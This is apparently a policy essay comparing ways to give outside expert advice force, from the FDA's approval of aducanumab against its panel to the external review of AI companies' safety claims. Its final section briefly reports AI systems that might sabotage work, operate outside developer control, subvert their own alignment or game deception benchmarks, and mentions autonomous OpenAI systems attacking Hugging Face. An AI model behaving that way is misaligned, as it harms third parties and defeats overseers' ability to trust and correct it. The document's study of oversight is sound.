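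The FDA had begun some of this itself. In July 2021 Peter Stein, the head of its Office of New Drugs, proposed best practices for preparing for committee meetings, including how to use joint documents and handle disagreements among staff. He also proposed training on recording contacts with companies. In August 2022 the agency told the committees that it was still carrying out the internal review's recommendations. It approved lecanemab in January 2023 without having updated the guidance.

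The inspector general's first report, in September 2022, covered late confirmatory trials. The FDA had granted accelerated approval to 278 applications, of which 104 still had unfinished trials, and 35 of those had missed their original completion date. So Biogen's 2029 deadline was part of a wider problem. But the 2025 review raised concerns about only three of 24 approvals, which suggests that the FDA's handling of aducanumab was far from typical.

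Congress changed the law on accelerated approval in a spending bill that President Biden signed on the day the House report appeared, so the report can't have prompted the changes, though the controversy may well have helped. The FDA can now require a confirmatory trial to be under way before it approves a drug. The agency must set conditions for the trial by the date of approval, which can include enrollment targets and milestones, and the company has to report progress every 180 days. The law also gives the agency a faster way to withdraw approval.

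Under these rules, the FDA could have required Biogen to start its trial before selling aducanumab, but it wouldn't have had to. The law lets a company facing a withdrawal ask for an advisory committee if none has already advised on the matter. But it doesn't require the FDA to consult a committee before relying on a new surrogate endpoint, or to return to one when the basis for approval changes, so every step the FDA took with the aducanumab panel would still be legal.

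### Was the panel right?

The panel decided that EMERGE, the positive trial, wasn't good enough to be the main evidence that aducanumab worked. That judgment could be right even if the drug did work. Biogen abandoned the trial that would have directly tested whether it did, so the best remaining evidence comes from two similar antibodies.

Lecanemab, from Eisai and Biogen, had a single large trial with 1,795 participants. After 18 months, patients on the drug declined 0.45 points less on the CDR-SB than patients on placebo (95% confidence interval 0.23 to 0.67), or 27% less. In June 2023 the committee that had rejected the case for aducanumab, now with different members, voted 6–0 that this trial confirmed a clinical benefit. The FDA granted ordinary approval the next month.

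Eli Lilly's donanemab did slightly better, with a difference of 0.67 points (0.40 to 0.95) in patients with low or medium levels of tau. In June 2024 the committee voted 11–0 that it was effective and 11–0 that its benefits outweighed its risks. The FDA approved it on 2 July.

Lecanemab's measured benefit was barely larger than the 0.39 points in EMERGE, yet the panels voted in opposite directions, so the aducanumab panel probably wasn't simply objecting to amyloid drugs or to small effects. Lecanemab's trial had run to its planned end, and there was no second trial of the same design that had failed to find a benefit.

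The new trials also provide a rough way to check whether aducanumab worked. *Amyloid-beta-targeting monoclonal antibodies in early Alzheimer's disease* (Haddad Santos and Pereira da Silva, 2026) cites an estimate by Ackley and colleagues that removing 10 centiloids of plaque slows decline by about 0.06 points on the CDR-SB. The centiloid scale puts a typical young, healthy brain at 0 and a typical patient with mild Alzheimer's dementia at 100. Multiplying the estimate by the amount of plaque each drug removed gives an expected benefit, which can be compared with the observed one.

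| Trial | Plaque removed compared with placebo (centiloids) | Expected benefit (CDR-SB points) | Measured benefit (CDR-SB points) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Aducanumab, EMERGE | 64.2 | 0.39 | 0.39 |
| Aducanumab, ENGAGE | 53.5 | 0.32 | −0.03 |
| Lecanemab | 59.1 | 0.35 | 0.45 |
| Donanemab | 88.2 | 0.53 | 0.67 |

EMERGE fits the estimate almost perfectly, but for ENGAGE the expected benefit of 0.32 points is just above the most its confidence interval allows (0.26). The estimate assumes that the drugs affect thinking only by removing plaque. Ackley and colleagues based it partly on the lecanemab and donanemab trials, so those two rows aren't independent checks. Their data also included the two unsuccessful trials of gantenerumab. Even so, it now looks more likely than it did in 2021 that aducanumab slowed decline slightly and that ENGAGE's result was partly bad luck.

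That would make the FDA's bet on plaque removal better than its critics thought, though not necessarily good for patients. Brain scans showed swelling in 35% of people on high-dose aducanumab and 12.6% of those on lecanemab, while aducanumab's benefit was at best similar to lecanemab's.

Researchers still disagree about whether a benefit of this size matters. In April 2026 Cochrane, an international network that reviews medical evidence, pooled 17 trials of seven anti-amyloid antibodies, covering 20,342 participants. Its review, *Are medicines (anti-amyloid monoclonal antibodies) that reduce the build-up of abnormal proteins*, calls the effect on thinking and dementia severity after 18 months "trivial" and the effect on daily function small at best. The pooled difference is about 0.29 points on the CDR-SB. Brain swelling affected 119 in 1,000 people on the drugs and 12 in 1,000 on placebo.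 The reviewers concluded that removing amyloid doesn't seem to bring meaningful benefits and that research should turn to other mechanisms.

On this reading, the panel was right about more than the quality of the evidence, and its doubts could also apply to the two drugs that later panels endorsed.

Many Alzheimer's researchers objected to the pooling. Applied Clinical Trials (2026) noted that 15 of the 17 trials had tested failed or withdrawn drugs. Tijms, van Harten and colleagues (2026), in *Analytical framing of Amyloid beta monoclonal antibody trials in Alzheimer's disease*, compared the method to testing a vacuum, a sponge, a mop and a degreaser on different kinds of dirt and concluding that cleaning doesn't work. They pointed out that about two thirds of the variation in the CDR-SB results reflected real differences between trials rather than chance, which makes an average hard to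 interpret. (One of them works for the Alzheimer's Association, which had campaigned for access to aducanumab.)

The objection is sound in theory. Four of the seven antibodies removed plaque incompletely or not at all, so their failures can't show what happens when a drug clears it. But leaving out the weak drugs may not change the average much. Haddad Santos and Pereira da Silva cite an analysis of only lecanemab and aducanumab in which the standardized effect on the CDR-SB was about a sixth larger than Cochrane's. They also note that even the separate results for lecanemab and donanemab fall short of the usual thresholds for a difference that matters to patients, about 1 point in mild cognitive impairment and 2 points in mild dementia.

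Supporters of the drugs reply that 18 months is too short and that the benefit may grow. Over three years of follow-up, people who took lecanemab from the start were less likely to have worsened than people who switched to it from placebo after 18 months (hazard ratio 0.70, 95% confidence interval 0.59 to 0.84). The figure for donanemab was similar. These are the companies' own exploratory analyses, and only 464 of the 1,616 people who received lecanemab had reached three years of treatment. The gap between people who started early and those who started late persisted, but the early starters' decline did not slow any further.

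Perlmutter had warned at the 2020 meeting that approving aducanumab on weak data could delay good treatments. Something similar happened to lecanemab, though not in the way he described. The restrictions Medicare wrote with aducanumab in mind applied to every antibody with accelerated approval. From January to July 2023, older Americans could legally get lecanemab, but Medicare wouldn't pay for it outside a study.

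## Ways to give outside advice more force

The FDA broke no rule when it approved aducanumab against its advisory panel's advice, and it could do the same under the reforms that followed. Outside experts elsewhere have more power over the final decision, though only some of them have a veto.

| Arrangement | Working example | What happens when officials disagree with the experts |
|---|---|---|
| Pure advice | FDA drug committees | Officials consider the advice and decide |
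| Duty to explain | US Environmental Protection Agency, on air pollution limits | Officials must publish reasons, which a court can examine |
| Duty to reconvene | The FDA's second meeting on the ALS drug AMX0035 (voluntary) | Officials must ask the panel again before deciding on new grounds |
| Default adoption | European Commission, on new medicines | The Commission must give detailed reasons and consult the member states |
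| Binding refusal | Review boards for research on people | The research can't start |

### A duty to explain

The Environmental Protection Agency (EPA) sets national limits on common air pollutants. The Clean Air Act requires a committee of seven outside experts, the Clean Air Scientific Advisory Committee, to review the limits every five years and recommend changes. The EPA can reject the advice, but if its proposed limit differs from the recommendation in any important respect, it must publish its reasons with the proposal. Anyone the rule affects can challenge those reasons in court.

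In 2006 the committee wanted to lower the annual limit for fine particles from 15 micrograms per cubic meter to 13 or 14, but the EPA kept it at 15. A federal appeals court ruled in 2009 that the agency hadn't adequately explained why 15 was safe enough, and the EPA lowered the limit to 12 in 2012. So the duty had some effect, but the old limit stayed in place for those six years.

The committee's advice had less force on ozone. It recommended a limit between 60 and 70 parts per billion, but in 2008 the EPA chose 75. The same court upheld that choice in 2013, partly because the committee hadn't made clear whether its upper figure was a scientific finding or a policy judgment about how much protection people should have. An agency needs a scientific reason to reject a scientific finding, but it can make its own policy judgments. Under this kind of rule, advisers who want their advice to carry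 weight therefore have to say which parts are scientific findings and which are policy judgments.

FDA officials already have to document why they approved a drug, and they wrote at length about aducanumab. But they didn't have to answer the panel before approving the drug, and nobody outside the agency could test their answer. The Federation of American Scientists' *FDA Staff and Leadership Disagreements and the Role of the AdComm* cites a survey of more than 400 current and former committee members, in which 94% said the FDA should develop a process for explaining decisions that go against their recommendations.

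A duty like the EPA's would probably be weaker at the FDA, because such a duty depends on someone being able to sue. A company can challenge the rejection of its drug, but it's hard to find anyone with legal standing to challenge an approval. In 2024 the Supreme Court threw out a case by doctors who objected to the FDA's looser rules for the abortion pill mifepristone, because the rules hadn't injured them. An insurer that had to pay for a doubtful drug might have a better claim to standing.

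### A duty to go back to the panel

Joel Perlmutter resigned from the aducanumab committee because the FDA approved the drug without discussing it further with the panel. His complaint suggests a fairly modest rule requiring officials to consult the panel again if the legal basis for a decision changes after the vote or if they rely on important new evidence.

Both things happened with aducanumab, so under this rule officials would have had to ask the panel whether removing plaque was reasonably likely to help patients. The panel might even have voted yes. Asking would have delayed the decision by some months, judging by the FDA's two meetings on AMX0035, which were a little over five months apart.

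The difficult part is deciding what counts as new. Companies often send the FDA further analyses, and a rule that covered all of them would require too many committee meetings. The rule could apply only to a change in the type of approval and to trial results that officials plan to cite in explaining their decision. A narrower recommendation from the health department's inspector general would have the FDA define when its staff must consult an internal council on accelerated approvals, which would involve more senior officials but no outsiders.

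### An opinion that officials normally adopt

In the European Union, the European Medicines Agency's drug committee assesses a new medicine and adopts an opinion. The European Commission, the EU's executive, then makes the legal decision. If the Commission wants to depart from the opinion, it must attach a detailed explanation to its draft decision and submit the draft to representatives of the member states.

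The European Commission hardly ever departs from the European Medicines Agency's opinion on whether to authorize a drug. One exception came in 2012, when it refused to authorize Orphacol, a treatment for a rare liver disorder, despite a favorable opinion. The EU's General Court annulled the refusal the next year.

The committee recommended against approving aducanumab in December 2021, six months after the FDA had approved it. The members found that the two main trials conflicted and didn't show overall that the drug worked. They also said nobody had established a link between removing plaque and patients getting better, which the FDA had relied on. Biogen asked for a re-examination but withdrew its application in April 2022, so the Commission never had to decide.

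In July 2024 the committee recommended refusing lecanemab because its benefit didn't outweigh the risk of brain swelling and bleeding. Eisai, the applicant, used its right to a re-examination, in which different committee members lead a new assessment. In November the committee recommended the drug only for patients with no more than one copy of the ApoE ε4 gene variant. In the main trial, 8.9% of such patients on lecanemab had brain swelling, compared with 12.6% of all patients on the drug.

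Before acting on this opinion, the Commission asked the committee in January 2025 whether safety information that had come out since November changed anything. The committee said it didn't, and the Commission authorized lecanemab in April, with the patients at highest risk excluded. That was 21 months after the drug's ordinary approval in the United States, but the second review accounted for only a few months of the delay. This second review is close to the duty to reconvene that the FDA lacks.

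Europe is a flawed model for outside review. National governments nominate most of the European committee's members, who largely come from national drug regulators, and their teams assess the application in detail. They are more like the FDA's own reviewers than a panel of professors who meet for a day. Groups of outside specialists also advise the committee, but it can disregard their advice. So the European system gives technical staff great weight relative to politicians, but it doesn't give outsiders the same weight.

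### A binding refusal

Institutional review boards check research on people before it starts. Under the US rules for federally supported research, a board can approve a study, require changes or reject it. Officials at a university or hospital may still stop an approved study, but they can't approve one that the board has rejected.

A board that rejects a study must give its reasons in writing and let the researcher respond. Researchers also need the board's permission before they change an approved study, except to remove an immediate danger to participants.

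But a veto doesn't make reviewers independent or careful. A board needs only five members, and only one has to come from outside the institution. Researchers can also use commercial boards, which charge for their reviews. In 2009 investigators from GAO, the congressional audit office, sent three boards a made-up study of a surgical gel. Two rejected it, but the third, a commercial board called Coast, approved it unanimously.

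A binding refusal of a drug would affect everyone who might have taken it, whereas a refusal by one of these boards usually affects a single study, which the researcher can revise and resubmit.

### What a binding vote would have changed

Counts published by Daval and colleagues give a rough estimate of the effect a binding refusal would have had at the FDA. From 2010 to 2021, committees voted against the first approval of 66 drugs. A year after the vote, 58 were still unapproved. A rule that no drug could reach the market within a year of a negative vote would therefore have stopped eight drugs in twelve years.

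Over a longer period the rule matters much more, and the result depends on whether the company can get a second vote.

| What happened to the 66 drugs by November 2022 | Drugs | Under a binding refusal |
|---|---|---|
| Approved within a year of the vote | 8 | Blocked |
| Approved later, without a second vote | 12 | Blocked unless a panel met again and agreed |
| Approved later, after a positive second vote | 6 | Allowed if second votes count, otherwise blocked |
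| Not approved | 40 | No change |

A permanent veto would have blocked 26 drugs, many of which probably had better evidence by the time the FDA approved them. With second votes, the six that won one would have gone ahead and the other 20 would have needed one. It's tempting to assume that most of the 20 would have won, since all six of the drugs that went back did. But the FDA chose which drugs to take back, and it may have chosen the ones whose new evidence was strong. (A second vote isn't infallible either. One of the six, the weight-loss drug lorcaserin, left the market in 2020 because of a possible cancer risk.)

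Would blocking the eight have been good for patients? The cases I would expect to settle this don't agree.

In 2014 an advisory committee voted to wait for a larger trial of olaparib, an ovarian cancer drug. Six months later the FDA approved the drug for a different group of patients from the one the committee had considered. The larger trial succeeded, and in 2017 the FDA approved the use that the committee had wanted to wait for. In 2022 the manufacturer withdrew the use approved in 2014, because a later study suggested that some of those patients might die sooner on olaparib than on chemotherapy. In hindsight, caution looks good for olaparib but less good for selinexor, a multiple myeloma drug that the FDA approved in July 2019 against a committee's vote to wait. The awaited trial was positive, and the FDA approved a wider use in December 2020, so waiting would have delayed some patients'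 access by about 17 months.

These estimates assume that nothing else would have changed, which is unlikely. Members might be more cautious, or less cautious, if they knew their vote was final. Officials could also avoid a veto by not holding a meeting, and they already skip meetings for most new drugs. A binding vote would do little without a rule about when the FDA must consult a committee.

A veto might not have stopped aducanumab. The panel rejected only the main evidence of clinical benefit, and the FDA approved the drug because it removed plaque, so officials could have said they respected the vote. In this case, requiring the FDA to reconvene the panel would have been more useful than a veto.

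If votes had been binding in both directions, most of the reversals would have been forced approvals. A year after the vote, the FDA had still not approved 22 drugs that committees had supported, compared with the eight it had approved against their advice. Some of the forced approvals might have come before the agency had finished checking the factory or agreeing on the label.

### The case for a veto

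The best argument for making outside advice binding is that it would protect decisions when an agency has grown too close to a company. The FDA staff who had worked with Biogen on aducanumab also helped decide whether to approve it. A veto would have let the panel block the approval instead of leaving the agency free to answer the panel's doubts in a memo. Binding advice could also protect officials from pressure by patients and politicians, since officials could truthfully say that the decision wasn't theirs alone.

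A veto might also make the work more attractive to advisers. They read hundreds of pages for a meeting, and three resigned after the FDA approved aducanumab against its panel's advice. The Federation of American Scientists' *The Future of Voting for FDA Advisory Committees* reports that 87% of the 30 current and former members interviewed rated voting as very important, the top score on a five-point scale. In the larger survey, 95% wanted to keep votes on a product's benefits and risks.

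However, these answers show only that advisers want to vote and to hear why the agency rejected their advice. They may not want to make the final decision, which would bring more lobbying and blame. Requiring the agency to explain its rejections might give them most of what they want.

### The case against

FDA officials answer to Congress and the courts for a drug approval, and part-time advisers don't. The panel also knows less than the agency, and further evidence often arrives after the panel has voted. The FDA's extra months with an application are useful, even if the agency used them badly on aducanumab.

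In the United States there is also a constitutional difficulty. People who exercise significant federal power generally have to be officers of the government, under the supervision of someone the President appoints. In *Kennedy v. Braidwood Management* (2025), the Supreme Court considered a panel of experts whose recommendations decide which preventive services insurers must cover. It upheld the arrangement because the health secretary can remove the members at will and block their recommendations before they take effect. A drug committee with a real veto would probably need similar supervision, which would put it under the control of the department it was supposed to restrain. (A private organization that wanted to bind itself to outside reviewers wouldn't face this problem.)

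Finally, the more a panel's vote matters, the more reason officials have to choose members who will vote their way. The clearest recent example comes from vaccines.

### The vaccine committee

The Advisory Committee on Immunization Practices (ACIP) recommends which vaccines Americans should get and when. The director of the Centers for Disease Control and Prevention (CDC) can adopt, change or reject its recommendations, but their legal effects give the committee much more force than an FDA panel has. Private insurers and Medicaid must cover a vaccine once the director adopts the committee's recommendation. The committee itself also sets the list of vaccines that a federal program buys for children, and many state laws refer to its recommendations (Congressional Research Service, *Changes to CDC Vaccine Recommendations in 2025 and 2026*, 2026).

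On 9 June 2025 Health Secretary Robert F. Kennedy Jr. dismissed all 17 members. He said the committee would no longer be "a rubber stamp for industry profit-taking agendas", according to California Insider. He named the first replacements two days later. Selection had previously taken about two years and involved public calls for candidates, letters of recommendation and a steering committee review.

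In September the new committee voted to stop recommending routine COVID-19 vaccination and leave the choice to patients and their doctors. In December it voted 8–3 to make a similar change for the hepatitis B shot given at birth to babies whose mothers test negative for the virus. The CDC adopted both recommendations.

The American Academy of Pediatrics and other medical groups sued. The Federal Advisory Committee Act requires a committee's membership to be "fairly balanced" in its points of view and for the work it has to do. On 16 March 2026, a federal judge found that the new committee probably broke this rule (Murphy, 2026, *Memorandum and Order on Plaintiffs’ Motion for Preliminary Injunction*). Of its 15 members, at most six appeared to have meaningful experience with vaccines. The judge suspended 13 appointments and the committee's disputed votes while the case continues.

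The government's objections are worth taking seriously. Two Justice Department lawyers, Woodward and Zorn (2026), argued in *Motion to Expedite Appeal and for Expedited Briefing Schedule* that judges shouldn't check the credentials of individual advisers, and that the order gave courts a template for doing so across the government. They also argued that the committee's recommendations bind nobody until the CDC director adopts them, so any challenge should target the director's decisions. The government had appealed only the part of the order that suspended the appointments, and the appeals court seemed to share some of the lawyers' doubts about that remedy. Raymond (2026) reported in *US appeals court weighs block on Kennedy’s vaccine panel appointments* that the court's chief judge said at a hearing on 6 October that it was hard to tell what harm the suspension was meant to address.

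The case shows that the law can limit packing, but slowly. Nine months passed between the dismissals and the ruling, during which the new members' votes became national policy. The remedy also left the committee without enough members to act. By the October hearing, it had canceled two meetings and hadn't met since the ruling. Woodward and Zorn warned that no newly licensed vaccine for flu, COVID-19 or RSV (another respiratory virus) could join the schedule until the committee could vote. Any system that can't act without the experts' consent runs this risk, because disabling the panel has the same effect as a refusal.

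Kennedy meanwhile kept control of the membership. In April 2026 his department published a new committee charter that changed the requirements for members. Richard Hughes IV, a lawyer for the pediatricians, said it "does not cure the problems we are challenging", according to *New ACIP charter could allow RFK Jr. to further restrict vaccine access* from CIDRAP, the University of Minnesota's infectious disease center. The department withdrew that version and issued another in May. CIDRAP's update *The State of US Vaccine Policy* (2026) reports that the May charter calls only for a balanced range of scientific, clinical and public health expertise. The charter leaves the final say over appointments with Kennedy and doesn't specify how often the committee should meet.

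Officials also bypassed the committee, even after Kennedy replaced its members. In January 2026 the CDC cut the number of routine childhood vaccines from 17 to 11 on the recommendation of three senior officials from other agencies, without consulting ACIP. Murphy suspended that change too. In August President Trump signed an executive order that recommended fewer vaccines for most children. Law360's *Trump Revives Push To Reduce Kids' Vaccine Schedule* described the order as a response to a legal setback. The order also called for giving childhood vaccines at separate visits as far as feasible, according to Contemporary Pediatrics (2026).

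Committees can be packed even when they have little power. The EPA's clean-air committee can only make the agency explain itself, yet administrators from both parties have dismissed all its members, in 2021 and again in 2025. The FDA's peptide panel, whose votes were not binding, included people who promoted the products under review. Kennedy had strong views on vaccines long before he took office, and he might have replaced a weaker committee as well. Still, a veto would give officials more reason to pack a committee, and it could weaken the legal defense against packing. The balance rule that Murphy applied covers *advisory* committees, so Congress might have to write a new one for a panel that makes decisions.

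The committee's advisory status also limited what the medical groups regard as damage. The American Academy of Pediatrics published its own vaccine schedule, and doctors were free to follow it. The main association of health insurers said its members would keep covering every vaccine that the committee had recommended before 2025, at no cost to patients, through the end of 2027. Insurers could do this because the law sets only a minimum for what they must cover.

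## Outside review of AI companies' safety research today

Most outside review of AI companies happens at the company's request. The company usually picks the reviewers, agrees with them on what they may see and publish, and decides what to do with their advice. Meanwhile, AI systems are doing more of the research that these reviewers would have to judge.

### Safety research by AI systems

AI-generated safety research consists of experiments, analyses and arguments about the safety of AI systems that AI systems largely produce. A person is still doing the research if they have a chatbot fix a plotting script, but mostly isn't if they set a goal and a budget and leave the AI to pick the hypotheses, run the experiments and write up the results. A lot of work falls between these cases, and companies rarely say how much.

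The clearest published examples come from Anthropic, which makes the Claude models. Anthropic's *Automated Alignment Researchers* (2026) describes a test of Claude as a researcher in alignment, the field that tries to make AI systems do what people intend. The task was weak-to-strong supervision, in which a weaker model has to train a stronger one. Researchers study it because people may one day have to supervise systems smarter than they are. The usual measure is the performance gap recovered:

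(s − w) / (c − w)

Here w is the weak teacher's score, s is the score of the student it trained, and c is the score the student would reach if it learned from correct answers. According to Jengar (2026), in *Anthropic's AI Researchers Outperform Humans 4x on Alignment Task*, human researchers recovered 23% of the gap between w and c in seven days, and nine copies of Claude Opus 4.6 recovered 97% in five days. If the teacher gets 60% of questions right and the student's ceiling is 80%, recovering 23% of the gap would put the student at 64.6%, and recovering 97% would put it at 79.4%. The Claude copies worked for a total of 800 hours, at a cost of about $18,000.

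In August 2026 Anthropic went further and had Claude, without supervision, train other models to behave better on public benchmarks. The work covered ten alignment failures, including deception, sycophancy (telling users what they want to hear) and giving in to jailbreaks (prompts designed to get around a model's safety training). Anthropic reports that Claude's methods beat ideas from experienced researchers and left the models' other abilities intact. The best method also worked on a model 4.5 times larger, which still looked safer under Petri, an automated audit that probes a model over several turns of conversation.

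Both experiments gave Claude a score to improve, which suits an AI that can try many ideas quickly. Much safety research has no such score, and Anthropic calls measuring success in alignment research "enormously challenging". A model that does better on a deception benchmark may have become more honest, or it may have learned what the benchmark tests for. The Petri audit is a partial check on this, but it is also automated. A reviewer would also want to know how many methods Claude tried before reporting the best one, for the same reason the aducanumab panel distrusted analyses Biogen chose after seeing its data.

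It's harder to tell how much AI-generated safety research other companies do, but outsiders have some evidence about AI's role in research more generally. In November 2026, METR, a nonprofit that assesses the capabilities and risks of AI systems, published a report on Anthropic's use of AI to develop new models faster. According to NPR's *OpenAI announces new AI safety program; researchers worry it won't be enough* (2026), the report raised concerns about how close the leading companies are to having AI build more powerful AI on its own.

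### METR's reviews of Anthropic's risk reports

Anthropic writes risk reports in which it argues that its models are unlikely to cause a catastrophe, and it has asked METR to review several of them. Of the documents the AI industry produces, these reports are the most similar to a sponsor's drug application.

The first review was METR's *Review of the Anthropic Summer 2025 Pilot Sabotage Risk Report* (2025). Anthropic had argued that there was a "very low but not negligible" risk of Claude Opus 4 and 4.1 acting on their own in ways that contribute to a later catastrophe. It gave METR both the redacted and unredacted drafts, so METR could judge whether the deleted passages mattered. METR agreed with Anthropic's risk assessment.

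The next two reviews covered reports from February 2026. METR (2026) reviewed the 11 February version of the sabotage report on Claude Opus 4.6, then a revised version dated 3 March, and published both reviews. The second, *Review of the Anthropic Sabotage Risk Report* (2026), found that Anthropic had generally presented its evidence clearly but that some parts needed more analysis.

METR was more critical of a section on automated research and development, in which Anthropic had argued that there was very low catastrophic risk from Claude Opus 4.6, or any less capable Anthropic model, automating research in any field. METR had seen non-public material as well as the report, and its *Review of “Risks from automated R&D” section in the Anthropic Risk Report* found that the report did not adequately support this conclusion. That doesn't mean METR thought the risk was high, because a conclusion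 can be true even when the argument for it is inadequate, as may have happened with aducanumab.

METR (2026) expected Anthropic to revise the public report, so it wrote an updated review that accounted for the planned changes and reached the same verdict. METR also published the original review and recommended that people read that one, because it covers the report as Anthropic first submitted it. Publishing the original is good practice because revisions can make a company's first attempt look better than it was. Similarly, a count of how often the FDA follows its advisers would leave out the first vote on the ALS drug AMX0035 if it included only the second.

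Anthropic still decides whether a review takes place. Its next risk report came out in August 2026. Zvi Mowshowitz, who writes a newsletter on AI, said in *Anthropic Risk Report* that the Long-Term Benefit Trust had the authority to request an external review of the report but hadn't. The trust is an outside body with a say over who sits on Anthropic's board. Mowshowitz thought it should at least ask for a review next time.

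METR has also tried reviewing several companies at once. For its *Frontier Risk Report (February to March 2026)*, Anthropic, Google, Meta and OpenAI took part in a pilot assessment of whether AI agents working inside the companies could start operating outside their developers' control. METR states at the start of the report that, except where it notes otherwise, the companies' redactions removed nothing important to its conclusions. Readers can't check that, but they at least have the word of a reviewer that saw the redacted text.

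### The gpt-oss recommendations

OpenAI left an unusually clear record of which advice it took when it released gpt-oss in August 2025. The two gpt-oss models have open weights, meaning that anyone can download them, retrain them and remove their safeguards, and OpenAI couldn't withdraw them after release. Before the release, OpenAI retrained the larger model to be as dangerous as possible in biology and hacking, to find out what an attacker might achieve.

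OpenAI asked outsiders to review this method rather than repeat the tests, because the retraining took so many resources. It showed METR, one of the reviewers, an early draft of the study, a description of the training data, and transcripts of tests on o4-mini, the existing model on which OpenAI had first tried the method (METR, 2025). METR and the other reviewers then questioned the researchers.

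METR submitted 17 recommendations. OpenAI received 22 in total from its reviewers and acted on 11, including nine of the 12 that the reviewers considered most urgent. For example, it replaced an outdated virology test but declined to drop a test of laboratory troubleshooting that a reviewer thought had limited coverage. The model card, which OpenAI published with the models, lists the recommendations the company adopted and those it didn't, with its reasons.

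OpenAI's acceptance of half the recommendations and the FDA's 88% agreement with its committees measure different things. An FDA committee votes mostly on the decision the agency has to make, while these recommendations ranged from new experiments to clearer wording. A company can accept many small recommendations while ignoring the most important one. The list of reasons is more useful than the percentage because outsiders can see what OpenAI declined to do and judge whether its reasons are sound. The FDA gave the aducanumab panel no such list before approving the drug.

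The reviewers' task was limited similarly to the aducanumab panel's. METR did not assess the model's overall capabilities or whether OpenAI should release the weights. OpenAI left the conclusion to its own Safety Advisory Group, which found that even the retrained model did not reach the company's "High" level of capability in biology or hacking. The outside reviewers improved the method, but the public record doesn't show whether they agreed with that finding.

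### The UK institute and the new assessors

The UK AI Security Institute is a government body that tests leading models, often before release. It isn't a regulator and doesn't certify models as safe, and companies give it access by agreement. OpenAI said in a survey published by the Future of Life Institute (2025), a nonprofit that campaigns on AI risk, that it had worked with the UK institute, its US counterpart and private testers. The outside testers of OpenAI's o3 model received early checkpoints (versions saved during training) and candidates for release.

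OpenAI said it reports the testers' findings in its own documents "where possible and relevant", which gives the company a lot of discretion. The UK institute can also publish its own findings. In late 2024 it released joint reports with its US counterpart on models from Anthropic and OpenAI. It has a clear advantage over private reviewers because no AI company pays it or chooses its staff, though a company could still refuse it access.

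In September 2026, after OpenAI's autonomous systems attacked Hugging Face, a site where developers share AI models, Anthropic and OpenAI promised more ambitious outside review. Anthropic pledged to let independent evaluators work inside the company, and Sam Altman, OpenAI's chief executive, then promised "employee-like access". Both companies also said that evaluators should control what they publish. A month later, Reuters' *Behind AI industry's call for independent reviews* (2026) reported that in private talks both had sought significant control over what evaluators published, because they feared for their trade secrets. Under one proposal, company employees would watch the evaluators work.

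The companies have reason to worry, because an evaluator who has seen how one laboratory trains its models could be very valuable to a rival. But reviewers often need the details of training to judge a model's risk, so a rule that protects secrets will also hide some of the evidence. Drug regulators face less of this problem because the FDA's reviewers are government employees and can see a sponsor's confidential data without publishing it.

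On 16 November OpenAI named METR, Apollo Research, Transluce and Goodfire as its first four assessors in *Our first phase of embedded assessments*. Two of them have explained their terms in some detail. Apollo Research's *A Pilot Towards Embedded Evaluations* (2026) says that six of its staff will spend four months looking for signs that models try to subvert their own alignment, or that of their successors, during training, testing and use inside OpenAI.

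Transluce's pilot is closer to a review of safety research, since its subject is OpenAI's own alignment tests. Its staff will spend six weeks at OpenAI checking how well those tests detect deception, manipulation and reward hacking, which means getting a high score without doing what the task intended. Transluce's *Announcing an Embedded Assessment Pilot with OpenAI* sets out the agreement:

- Transluce gets access to a handful of models, including at least one that OpenAI uses only internally, and can read their unedited written reasoning.
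- It may ask for more access, but OpenAI decides. Transluce will publish what it asked for and what OpenAI refused.
- OpenAI pays for computing but not for the work, and it must approve each member of the team.
- Transluce controls the text of its report. OpenAI sees it first and can request redactions of non-public information.
- Transluce can't publish results about internal-only models.
- The full report goes to the Safety and Security Committee of the OpenAI Foundation's board.

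The ban on publishing results about internal models is probably the most important restriction. Companies can use a model for their own research well before they sell it, so the public may be unable to learn anything about the model most likely to be producing a company's safety research. The board committee will see the unpublished results, which is better than nobody seeing them, but the committee is part of OpenAI's own governance.

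Transluce says the arrangement is not comparable to employee-like access. Sydney Von Arx, who founded the AI safety research group Nightingale, told NPR that only two of the four assessors seemed free to talk to employees, and that none could read the company's internal messages. She said conversations with staff matter because "they tell you what you're missing". OpenAI replied that no standards yet exist for this kind of assessment and that it expects to deepen the relationships over time.

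Mowshowitz (2026), in *OpenAI Somewhat Embeds Good Evaluators*, thought all four assessors were credible choices and was glad the program existed, but said it fell short of Altman's pledge. That seems about right. Still, the assessors' freedom to say publicly what they could not see is very valuable, because it helps readers judge how much to trust a reassuring conclusion.

### Two panels that judged AI-produced research

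The reviews so far concern companies' safety claims, whether or not an AI produced the research behind them. In November 2026, two expert groups judged work that AI systems had produced in physics and cryptography. In both cases, the experts could leave much of the checking to a computer.

A proof checker such as Lean verifies mathematical proofs written in a formal language. It tests every step against a small set of logical rules, so a reviewer no longer has to search hundreds of pages for a mistake. But it can't check whether the formal theorem is the one people care about. For example, Goldbach's conjecture is that every even number above 2 is the sum of two primes. If someone accidentally defined "prime" to include all odd numbers, the theorem would be trivial, and the checker would still accept the proof.

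The physics panel faced a subtler version of this problem. In October 2026 OpenAI announced an AI proof that quantum Yang–Mills theory, part of the mathematics behind the strong nuclear force, exists in a rigorous sense. In *Working with academic communities to build scientific understanding*, OpenAI described such manuscripts as raw research data and said it had asked outside experts to act as "shepherds" who would organize groups to understand them. David Gross chaired the group for this proof. Its other members were Michael Douglas, Arthur Jaffe, Igor Klebanov and Nikita Nekrasov. Jaffe had co-written the official statement of the Yang–Mills prize problem, so he knew what a solution had to prove.

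The panel first checked whether the definitions in the Lean proof matched the standard ones, and initially they didn't match well enough. Douglas, Gross and colleagues (2026), in *Proof by OpenAI of the existence of Quantum Yang-Mills Theory*, reported that the formal theorem was "a bit too weak" to establish that the theory OpenAI's model had constructed was Yang–Mills theory. They wrote stronger tests, which the submission passed. They also found that the submission did not properly credit the earlier work it relied on, and a proof checker would not have caught either problem.

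OpenAI had let the panel control the release of the material, a power that none of the safety assessors has. The panel withheld the proof while checking it, and other scientists objected. Lausson (2026), in *Sous pression des mathématiciens, les physiciens chargés de vérifier la preuve secrète*, reported in early November that the panel, under pressure from mathematicians, hoped to publish the Lean version the following week, but that the 1,147-page text would have to wait.

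By 25 November the panel was more convinced than before that a short hold was useful, because it let the panel publish a result together with an account of what the result proved. But its members also decided that the people who apply such a policy shouldn't also set it. They released everything they still held, marked as unassessed, and said they wouldn't delay anything else until physicists had discussed the question openly.

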